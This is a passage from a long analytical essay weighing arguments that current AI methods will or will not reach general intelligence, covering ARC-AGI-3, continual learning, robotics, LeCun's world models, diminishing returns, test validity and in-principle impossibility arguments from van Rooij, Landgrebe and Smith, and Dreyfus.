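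ARC Prize's paper made the stronger claim that AI can reason only in domains where it has enough knowledge and exact feedback, whereas human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. This contrast is too sharp, because people also reason better about familiar situations than about abstract rules with the same logic. The claim about AI is also harder to maintain after September, because Astra scored well on private games with unfamiliar mechanics. But someone could reply that the games all share one format, which developers have known since March.

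ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If that is right, a model that fails at them will probably have trouble with unfamiliar work elsewhere. A model that succeeds may still have trouble, because the games change only when the player acts, and the same action in the same state always has the same effect.

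Many situations also require abandoning a rule that used to work. The Wisconsin Card Sorting task tests this. Once the subject has learned to sort the cards by colour, for example, the tester usually switches the rule to shape without saying so. A person who keeps sorting by colour has learned a rule but not that it depends on the context. GPT-5 failed to earn the adaptation point on this task in 2025. A high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not show that a model can abandon a rule that has stopped working, because the games reward building on earlier rules.

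### A colleague who forgets every night

The games last minutes or hours, but most jobs require people to keep learning for months. An AI system that keeps notes but no memories between sessions would be like a very capable colleague who forgets everything each night and reads her own good notes each morning before starting work.

This arrangement could work well for facts and procedures. She can write down a client's name, the steps for closing the accounts and the reason the team rejected a supplier. Agno, a company that sells software for agents, tested something similar on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 37.33 without help. With notes written by GPT-5.6, it scored 96.42 and produced a third as much text. This was a vendor's own test, and the notes probably covered the same games, but it shows that one model can write useful instructions for another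 to use when a situation comes up again.

An agent needs good notes as well as a place to keep them, and how it uses what it keeps evidently matters a great deal too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of only 5.2% for an adapted version of the agent OpenClaw that had tools for memory and running code. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its own skills as it plays, which scored 20.54% on the public games and cost $774. A rival agent with the same model and interface also updated its skills, but it scored 8.25% and cost $5,674.

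The colleague would have more trouble with the following:

- **Things she didn't know were important.** If a customer mentions a house move in March and it explains a missed payment in June, she will only make the connection if she wrote down a remark that seemed irrelevant.
- **Notes she doesn't think to look for.** Suppose a client asked her never to phone. Weeks later her task is to confirm a meeting, and a search for "confirm meeting" may not find that request. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this by checking whether a system applies a person's corrections consistently and without a reminder.
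- **Skills that come from practice.** A radiologist with ten years of experience can't write down everything that makes one shadow look suspicious, and reading her notes wouldn't give a beginner her eye.
- **Mistakes.** If she records a wrong conclusion with confidence, she will believe it every morning, with no memory of how weak the evidence was.

A model can process hundreds of pages in seconds, so the amount of reading is a smaller problem for it than for a person. But its input is still limited. OpenAI used a limit of 175,000 tokens for its games, which 5,000 tokens of notes a day would fill in 35 working days. After that, the system has to summarise or search the notes, and it can lose details either way.

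Training a system overnight on its notes could turn some of them into skills, but it might also make the system worse at something else. Some researchers therefore regard continual learning as the main missing part of current systems. Good tests of it are scarce. A good test would give a system real work for several months, correct its mistakes, and check whether it repeats them and whether it still does its old tasks as well as before.

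### Roads and factories

In a game, a player can find out what an object does by touching it, and undo the move if it goes wrong. A driverless car can't safely test whether a lorry will give way by pulling out in front of it, so it has to rely more on reading the situation and on skills from earlier training, and recognise when those are not enough.

AGI Society includes driving and robotics among the long-standing tests outside text, and cites research by the driverless-taxi company Waymo comparing its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Such comparisons are the right way to judge safety in normal service. They are much less informative about unfamiliar conditions, because a company chooses where its cars drive and rare situations hardly affect an average. If a car crashes half as often as people on ordinary roads, but ten times as often in an unusual situation that accounts for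 one mile in a thousand, such as a police officer directing traffic against the lights, its overall crash rate is still only about half the human rate (0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.51).

A car can also stop and ask a person for help instead of adapting. That may be the safest choice for one car, but not if hundreds of cars stop at once because a power cut has turned off the traffic lights.

Robots have recently moved from demonstrations to real production. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96% success rate. A working line is a harder test than a laboratory, but one failure in 25 attempts is a lot on a line that handles thousands of parts. The figure also does not show how well the robot copes with change, because factories keep their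 lighting, layout and parts as constant as they can. Homes vary much more, and in late 2025 experts still counted useful household work among the things robots could not do.

To test adaptation, engineers would measure a system's performance before and after a change. They could move a robot to a production line with parts it had never handled, or a car to a city with different road markings, and count the failures and human interventions in the first hour, the first day and the first month. They would also need to record whether the system improved by itself or only after its developers retrained it.

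## Arguments that present methods will fall short

By late 2026 nobody had shown an AI system that could learn a job over several months or do the housework in an unfamiliar home. Many critics expect such gaps to last because they think the methods behind the leading systems cannot close them. Those methods are training on text and images, reinforcement learning, and a software harness that supplies tools and notes.

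What counts as a present method changes over time. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a 2019 list of arguments, covered techniques that were already known and involved no "qualitatively new ideas". The first reasoning models came five years later, though the reinforcement learning used to train them was already old in 2019. If these models count as a new idea, a critic could have been right about the methods of 2019 but wrong about how far AI would get by 2026.

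### The missing part

The most common argument picks out an ability that present systems lack:

1. General intelligence needs a particular ability, such as predicting what an action will do.
2. Present systems do not have it.
3. More training of the same kind will not supply it.
4. So present methods will not produce general AI.

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on convolutional networks, has defended this argument for years. In January 2025, according to a transcript from the World Economic Forum, he said language models lacked four abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. He left Meta that November to found AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative, so he now has a commercial interest in the argument.

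The alternative is a world model, which LeCun defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (quoted in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). In formal planning, the function γ(s, a) also gives the next state, but people write γ as a set of rules, whereas a world model has to learn from data such as video.

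Predicting video is hard because most of its detail is unpredictable. LeCun's example, as he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, is a pen balanced on a hand. Anyone can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction. He spent about ten years trying to predict every pixel and says that this essentially failed. His current design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next frame instead. A simple version of its loss is

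loss = ‖P(E(x_t), a_t) − E(x_(t+1))‖²

where E turns a video frame x into a short list of numbers, a is the action, and P predicts the next list from the current one. For the pen, the list could record that it is falling and leave out the direction. E could also cheat by giving every frame the same list, which would make the loss zero, so designers have to add something to the training that prevents this.

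LeCun also argues from quantities of data. In 2024, in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old had taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the text he compared it with. In November 2026 his figures were 2 megabytes a second for 16,000 waking hours, as the Chinese site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. That gives about 10^14 bytes, roughly the same as 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each. The ratio had dropped from fifty to about one, mainly because he had cut his estimate of the optic nerve's capacity by a factor of ten, but he still concluded that AI trained only on text can never reach human-level intelligence.

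The ratio is not the strongest part of the argument, because bytes are a poor measure of how much a child learns. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, and children born blind also grow up to be intelligent. Leading models also no longer train on text alone. A better reason to doubt present methods is that people rarely write down what everybody knows, such as how a wet glass feels when it starts to slip. The report of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (2025), makes this point in its chapter on AI with physical bodies. But the chapter also argues that an agent cannot learn how to act by passively watching video. This is a problem for LeCun's approach if it relies on video alone.

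LeCun's claim to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions is too strong. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote valid plans for 245 competition-style tasks without tools, which required it to work out correctly what each action would change. LeCun accepts that language models work well for code and mathematics, where he says the reasoning is essentially symbol manipulation. Formal planning is similar, because the symbols describe everything that matters in the task. His claim is much more plausible for the physical world.

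He also says that language models do not search for answers and that writing out steps is a very inefficient way to approach reasoning. But writing out steps is still a way of searching, even if it is inefficient.

**Symbols and reliability.** Gary Marcus also blames missing world models, by which he means representations of how things unfold over time. More than three years after GPT-2 appeared, he wrote in *Gaslighting and reality in AI* that its successors still failed at easy arithmetic word problems. Leading models have since solved Olympiad problems, so the failure was not permanent. Marcus usually proposes combining neural networks with symbolic methods, such as explicit rules and variables. Many researchers agree that symbols matter. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning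 would have to be symbolic. Only about 55% of respondents answered those questions, so the 61.8% amounts to about a third of all respondents.

If Marcus was claiming that useful AI would need both networks and symbols, his claim has held up well. Companies now sell many systems that combine the two, in which a language model writes a program, runs it and reads the result. If he was claiming that networks alone could not reason reliably over many steps, Gemini's unaided plans are strong evidence against that claim. Reliability is still a weakness, however, since models' 80% time horizons are much shorter than their 50% horizons.

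**Continual learning.** Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and several other researchers stress that models do not keep learning after training. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that AAAI's panel also named continuous learning and memory of past events among the missing parts. Stored notes make up for some of this, but not for skills that nobody can write down.

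The psychologist Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people do the difficult part of the work, framing the problem, before a model starts. He lists 17 things that people supply, including the training data, network design, objective and prompt, and only one that the machine does, adjusting parameters. He cites a study in which a language model seemed to diagnose patients better than doctors who also had access to one. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the model working alone, whereas the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes.

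Roitblat's list mixes two kinds of human help. A network's design is a one-time contribution, like the brain structure a child inherits, and does not make the trained system depend on people for each new task. A prompt that an expert has to rewrite for every task does. Roitblat is also wrong to infer that a trained model can do only simple things from the fact that adjusting its parameters is simple. His claim about choosing and framing problems is better supported, since OpenAI's researchers credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind the company's recent models.

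**Perception and movement.** The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He explained this pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so the skills that feel effortless to people may be the most complicated.

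LeCun used the same contrast at Davos in January 2026, saying that AI could pass the bar exam but that there were no domestic robots or level-five self-driving cars (Fortune, 2026). A level-five car could drive itself anywhere a person could. In October he added that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). A teenager also has some sixteen years of experience of moving objects, which LeCun would say machines lack. The comparison supports the first two premises of his argument, but it doesn't show that more training could never supply that experience.

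Robots face a particular shortage of data. Gamble explains that the best examples come from skilled people operating robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots and operators a company has. What one robot arm learns also needs adapting before another can use it. A world model might avoid both problems by learning from ordinary video how objects behave, regardless of who or what is handling them. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and several robotics companies are already building such models. If these models succeed, LeCun will have been right that language models were not enough on their own, but the existing companies may simply combine language models with world models.

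| Missing part | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in steps | Training supplied it for mathematics, code and many puzzles |
| Planning | Training supplied it for formal tasks; agents are weaker when the goal is vague |
| Exact calculation and search | The harness supplies programs and planners |
| Memory between sessions | The harness supplies notes, which can miss what matters |
| Learning lasting skills during use | Not supplied |
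| Choosing and framing problems | Mostly not supplied |
| Acting in unfamiliar physical surroundings | Not supplied, despite good results on some factory lines |

The third premise, that more training won't help, has therefore proved false for several of the parts that critics named most confidently. Most of the parts still missing are hard to train by the method that produced the others, because programs cannot check them quickly and with few resources.

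### Diminishing returns

Even if training could supply every missing part, it might need more money, electricity and useful data than are available. On this argument, each further gain needs several times more computation than the last, so progress will slow before it reaches general AI unless somebody finds a more efficient way to improve AI.

A simple model of such returns is

score = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

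Suppose a training run costs $300 million and every tenfold increase in computation adds five points to a score. The next five points would require a $3 billion run, the five after that $30 billion, and the five after that $300 billion. Progress can look steady for years if spending grows fast enough, but it slows when investors stop multiplying their spending. Steady progress today is therefore weak evidence about progress after that point.

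Data may also run out. LeCun estimates that the 20 to 30 trillion tokens in a typical training set are already close to all the text publicly available on the internet. Reinforcement learning can make new data from a model's own attempts, but each attempt yields little information. A model may write 30,000 tokens to solve a programming problem and learn only whether it passed or failed, whereas training on text prediction gives it a correction for every token.

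The philosopher Toby Ord has calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take a million data centres and about five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This is a strong reason to think that developers cannot repeat the recent increase in the same way. It is weaker evidence about how capable AI will become, because developers also change their methods. If they cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three every year, they would gain the equivalent of a tenfold increase in computation about every two years without spending more.

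In 2025 Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, said it had started to become obvious about a year earlier that "the benefits of scaling in the conventional sense had plateaued", as quoted in TechFinitive's *Today's large language models may never be good enough*. He may have been right about making models larger and training them on more text, but Epoch AI found that overall progress sped up in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared.

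The evidence from 2026 doesn't show a slowdown either. OpenAI's agents completed a growing share of their research tasks, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. But some economists attribute much of that acceleration to spending and other inputs. If they are right, the gains depend on budgets that cannot keep growing at the same rate. The best models can also be expensive to use, as Astra's cost per game on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

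AAAI's 2025 report contains the survey most often quoted in support of this argument. According to The Decoder, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. AAAI surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students.

Press reports often misreported the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said the question was about scaling up large language models, but it was about current AI approaches in general. It also applied the 76% to all 475 respondents. AAAI let people choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered on physical AI, for example, so the 76% may be based on far fewer people. Those who chose to answer questions about AGI may also have had stronger views than the rest.

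Some of the three quarters of researchers who thought scaling alone was unlikely to produce AGI may still have expected it soon, for example because they thought one new idea would produce it within five years. AAAI published the report in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released o3, and some respondents may not have counted reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks as scaling. The survey is good evidence that many academic researchers then expected to need new ideas, but not of how they would judge the systems of late 2026.

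### Passing a test and having the ability

All the evidence of progress so far comes from tests or from counts of completed tasks. Roitblat objects that success shows what level of performance a system reached but not how it got there. He sets out the mistake as a logical fallacy, affirming the consequent:

1. If a system has general intelligence, it will pass the test.
2. The system passed the test.
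3. Therefore it has general intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a method that works only on this test would also pass it. For example, Roitblat notes that Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1979 that winning at chess would need general intelligence. The best chess programs later won by searching through possible moves, and could do nothing else.

Tests designed for people can also mislead when given to language models. A child's vocabulary is a useful sign of intelligence because children pick up words by living and talking, and those who learn words easily tend to learn other things easily too. A language model's designers choose its vocabulary, so the size of that vocabulary is not a sign of intelligence. Scores also depend on practice. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, by 115 points.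 A model may have trained on the test itself, or on far more practice questions than any student could get through, as Gemini 3 probably did with ARC puzzles.

Roitblat is right that a pass proves nothing about the method. But scientists rarely need proof of that kind, and a pass can still make one explanation much more likely than another. Suppose we think it equally likely that a system has a general method and that it has a method specific to one test. On an old public test, either method would pass 90% of the time, so a pass leaves the odds at even. On a new, hidden test with unfamiliar rules, the general method might pass 80% of the time and the specific one 5%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a general method after a pass is

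0.5 × 0.80 / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 94%

The numbers are made up, but they show why fresh and hidden tests are a good reply to this objection. Good scores on Corrêa and colleagues' new planning tasks or ARC Prize's hidden games are better evidence of ability than good scores on old benchmarks. But each of these tests covers only one kind of task, so a system with a method for all games in ARC Prize's format could pass without being able to run a household.

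Where tests are weak, researchers can gather other evidence. They can alter a problem so that its answer changes, as Gu and colleagues did with medical images, or measure how quickly a system learns something new, as Chollet recommends. In real work, they can record how often a person had to choose the problem, rescue the attempt or reject the result, which would address Roitblat's complaint about hidden human help.

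Researchers can also look inside the model. In a study of the board game Othello, described by The Gradient, they trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves and could then work out where the pieces were from the numbers inside the network. This is direct evidence that predicting a sequence can produce a representation of the situation behind it. The Gradient warns against generalising from the study to models of ordinary language, because a full list of Othello moves determines where every piece is, while no collection of text describes the physical world so completely.

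In 2025, Roitblat made the testable claim that current models could not solve "insight problems" unless people had already published the answers. Solving such a problem requires a new way of looking at it. One example asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements one by one takes a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible.

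A model can repeat this famous solution from memory, but memory does not so easily explain how GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, which mathematicians wrote for the test. If OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof is correct, it will be an even clearer counterexample. These solutions may combine known techniques, but so do most proofs by mathematicians. Roitblat also holds that general intelligence includes deciding which problem to solve, and mathematics tests do not measure that.

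### Past failures and fallen limits

LeCun said at Brown University that human-level AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because over 70 years it had always been harder than researchers expected. History supports him. In a 1958 speech quoted by Roitblat, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and he expected the range of problems they could handle to match that of the human mind "in a visible future".

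This record of premature forecasts is a reason to distrust confident predictions, but it is only weak evidence that AGI is still far off. When a technology takes a long time to arrive, failed forecasts accumulate until it does, so the record would look the same whether AGI was two years away or two hundred.

A simple calculation shows how little the failures prove. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures alone. After n years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next m years is

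m / (n + m + 1)

With 70 years of failure, the chance in the next ten is 10/81, or about 12%, which is low but far from zero. The rule also assumes that a year of research in 1960, with the computers of the time, was as likely to succeed as a year of research in 2026. A better estimate has to account for what has changed, which the record of old forecasts doesn't show.

Predicted limits on AI have also repeatedly proved wrong. The blog post *My Bet* describes a cycle in which someone, usually Marcus, shows that a new model fails at a simple task and concludes that the task needs true intelligence. A larger model then does the task, and the critics find a slightly harder one. *The Long, Hype-Strewn Road to General Artificial Intelligence* (Mother Jones, 2022) argued that AGI was probably a century or so away, but acknowledged that DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, describe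 pictures and control a robot arm, did many things that people had once thought only an AGI could do.

Earlier wrong predictions are weak grounds for dismissing either the optimists or their critics. If the optimists' past failures showed that their current predictions will fail, the critics' past failures would show that every limit they now name will fall. People also remember the limits that fell and pay less attention to those that remain, such as the difficulty of building robots that can do housework. Each side still has to explain why its latest claim is better founded than its earlier ones.

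| Who and when | Prediction or claim | How it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer would be world chess champion within ten years | Much too early: Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Winning at chess would need general intelligence | Wrong |
| *My Bet*, 2022 | Larger models would fix the simple errors that critics found | Mostly right, though new training methods helped as well as size |
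| LeCun, January 2025 | Language models cannot reason or do complex planning | Wrong for mathematics and formal planning |
| LeCun, January 2025 | A new design would replace language models at the centre of AI within three to five years | Due between 2028 and 2030; they were still central |
| Roitblat, 2025 | Models cannot solve insight problems without a published answer | Probably wrong in mathematics |
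| Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Brundage bet that AI would do eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus bet against | Undecided |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI would do the work of software developers within a year and Nobel-level research within two | Due in January 2027 and January 2028 |

AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025) quotes LeCun, who forecasts a new design, as saying that "nobody in their right mind" would still use language models as the central component. Fortune reported Amodei's forecasts, and the one about software developers will be settled first. That forecast looked doubtful in late 2026, when OpenAI's agents completed only a quarter of one kind of programming task without help.

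The table is a small, hand-picked sample and leaves out vague forecasts. But sceptics have mostly been wrong when they said that a certain kind of system could not do a specific task, while optimists have mostly been wrong about how soon machines would do something. This is a reason to be suspicious of claims that no language model will ever pass a particular test, and of predicted dates for the arrival of general AI. LeCun's complaint about homes and roads has lasted longer than his complaints about reasoning, and a text benchmark cannot settle it.

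## Arguments that general AI is impossible or intractable in principle

LeCun thinks present methods will fall short of human-level AI but expects a different design to reach it. Other critics argue that no method could build it, or that none could do so in a realistic amount of time. The failures of today's systems cannot establish either claim, because the arguments must also hold for systems nobody has built yet.

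### Is it intractable to learn human behaviour?

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the input that even moderately large cases cannot be solved in practice. For an input of size n, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps when n is 100. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a computer running a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

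Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that building human-like AI by machine learning is intractable in this sense. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has error-free data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Each record pairs a situation s, written as a string of n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, below some maximum length, for which

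Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the chance that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would be human-like. The term ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but not too fast. If 10 out of 1,000 possible replies are human-like, a random choice is human-like 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The method may fail most of the time, as long as its chance of finding such a program is not negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues made the task this easy so that the result would apply all the more to real engineers.

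The proof connects this task, AI-by-Learning, to an abstract puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver must decide which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara published a proof that implies this puzzle is intractable.

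Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could feed it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", run it several times and test the resulting programs on fresh strings. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, the answer would be "perfect", and otherwise "chance". That would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist. The whole argument is:

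1. To build human-like AI by learning, an engineer has to solve AI-by-Learning.
2. Anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
3. No fast method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. Therefore no fast method builds human-like AI by learning.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They add that building a mind one ability at a time would not help, because a fast way to build and combine the parts would be a fast way to build the whole.

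Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the first two premises are about different tasks. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, so the second premise holds only if Ingenia's method can learn every such pattern. Building human-like AI requires learning only the patterns in human behaviour, which are highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on countless patterns that no person would produce.

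Guerzhoy exposes an error in the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that nobody can train a classifier on ImageNet, although researchers had done so by 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The proof does establish that some patterns are too hard for any fast method to learn, which computer scientists already accepted. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards.

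The proof covers only patterns a computer can generate quickly, and Van Rooij has suggested that this restriction matters. Guerzhoy answers that it is too weak, because hash functions satisfy it, and so does a source of gibberish that no person would write.

A more promising way to repair the argument is to note that people can follow complicated algorithms with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow every algorithm, and points out that learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible. But a person who saw only the coded messages could not learn to produce them either, so an AI that failed at this would still match people.

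Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in the journal that published the proof. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from human origins. Proofs of intractability usually assume that P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language, either the conjecture is false or people exist through an astronomically unlikely accident. This argument counts against the broader conclusion that engineers cannot remake human cognition. It does not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about learning from records of human behaviour, which evolution did not have.

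Guerzhoy acknowledges not having proved that human behaviour is feasible to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that nobody has proved that general AI is inevitable.

### Hard in the worst case, manageable in practice

A problem can be intractable in general even when most of the cases people care about are easy. Suppose a school must schedule 100 exams, each in the morning or the afternoon, under rules such as "chemistry in the morning or physics in the afternoon". There are about 10^30 possible timetables, but if every rule involves two exams, a program can quickly find a timetable or show that none exists. The program puts chemistry in the afternoon, which forces physics into the afternoon, which may force French into the morning, and so on. If it reaches a contradiction, it moves chemistry to the morning and tries again.

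If each rule involves three exams, fixing one exam often leaves a choice between the other two, so the chain of forced moves stops. Timetabling under such rules is a form of the satisfiability problem (SAT), and no known method solves every case quickly. But nobody designed the school's rules to be hard to satisfy. Many timetables may satisfy them, and the program may find one in a second. If it can't, the school can accept a timetable with two clashes and let a few pupils sit an exam the next day. The school could therefore get a usable timetable every year even if no method always finds a perfect one quickly.

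Guerzhoy makes the same point about learning, that proving a general problem is hard does not prove that a particular case is. Van Rooij and colleagues ruled out approximate as well as perfect success, so lowering the standard would not be enough to avoid their result. But their proof applies only to the hardest patterns, and they did not show that human behaviour is one of them.

Formal planning is also intractable in general, yet classical planners solve many large tasks. People face the same difficulty. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), which van Rooij co-wrote, notes that choosing a rational action can be intractable, and examines how human minds nevertheless cope with a complex world. Whatever the explanation, worst-case hardness has not prevented people from planning and acting as well as they do.

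### Does a machine need a model of the mind?

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that general AI is impossible for a different reason, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument against its critics. In outline, it is:

1. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only if people can obtain an adequate mathematical model of it.
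2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate model of such a system.
4. Therefore no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

They use "complex" for systems that exchange energy with their surroundings, evolve, depend on context and have no fixed set of possible states. They count trained neural networks as models, so their argument also covers systems that learn from data.

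Landgrebe and Smith support the third premise formally by arguing that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the economics literature, in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, but a win and a loss together multiply one player's money by 0.9, a fall of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has 52 cents.

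Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human life keeps producing new kinds of situation, distribution shift is unavoidable, and low error in testing does not guarantee low error in use. They are right that testing gives no such guarantee, but a system can work without one. Their example of a gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model, since a line of arithmetic describes it completely. They reply that real complex systems are not so simple. That may be true, but it means non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model.

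Some critics answer that the brain is a physical system, and that a powerful enough quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, reply that the simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, and would also have to account for the brain's surroundings. This is a good reply, because nobody can build AI from a simulation they can't set up. But it also makes their claim less absolute, because they accept that a computer could run the model and deny only that anyone could obtain it.

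The first premise is the weakest if "reproduce human intelligence" means doing what people can do. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can only partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But a forecast can be useful without tracking every gust of wind. Whether a partial model is good enough depends on the task and has to be tested.

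Landgrebe and Smith could object that Go, unlike ordinary life, has fixed rules. They say that people respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and predict that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests because they cannot cope with token sequences that were not in their training data. Taken literally, this prediction has already failed, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the new planning tasks even when the names were random strings. A weaker prediction, that AI systems will not stay reliable while their circumstances keep changing for months, is still open. But people, too, are prepared for new situations only by their biology and their past, and Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why similar preparation could never be enough for a machine.

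### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant and he submitted a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, revives his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Coping skilfully with everyday situations depends on a background of bodily skills, upbringing and shared customs.
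2. Nobody can write this background down completely as rules.
3. A computer can use only what people have written down for it.
4. Therefore no computer can cope with everyday situations as people do.

Riding a bicycle shows what he meant. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left. For a given tilt, the curvature of the turn is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but riders don't know this formula, and knowing it would not help them. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also argued that experts who try to state their rules usually drop to a lower level of skill. This was a serious problem for expert systems, which were programs meant to encode the knowledge of doctors and other specialists in explicit rules.

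The frame problem is the related difficulty of representing what an action leaves unchanged. When a robot lifts a block, the other blocks stay where they are and the table keeps its colour. With 10 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 10,000 statements that a particular action doesn't change a particular fact. Planning languages avoid this by assuming that every fact stays the same unless the action's listed effects change it. This works in Blocksworld, where the list is complete. In a kitchen, pulling a tablecloth also moves the plates, and a programmer would have to anticipate that effect to list it.

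Philosophers also use "frame problem" for the broader problem of how a mind picks out what is relevant from everything it knows without checking it all. According to Guerzhoy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving this problem, which is intractable in general. But people don't solve it in general either. They sometimes miss something relevant, as when they pull a tablecloth and break a plate, so a machine could match them without a perfect solution.

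Dreyfus's argument as stated does not apply to learned systems, because its third premise is false of them. Nobody writes down the rules that a neural network uses to tell cats from dogs. Fjelland accepts that AlphaGo handled tacit knowledge, since expert Go players can often say only that a position has "good shape". Similarly, a language model can predict that the plates will move and the walls won't, without a list of everything that moving the tablecloth leaves unchanged.

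Fjelland agrees with Dreyfus that computers are "not in the world". He thinks AlphaGo's tacit knowledge is limited to an idealised world of fixed rules, and that computers cannot understand causes because they cannot intervene. He argues that correlations alone do not distinguish a cause from an effect, but that removing the suspected cause can. His example is a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, when customers of one water company had 315 deaths per 10,000 households, compared with 37 for another. The physician John Snow suspected the water, and the epidemic ended after he sealed a pump.

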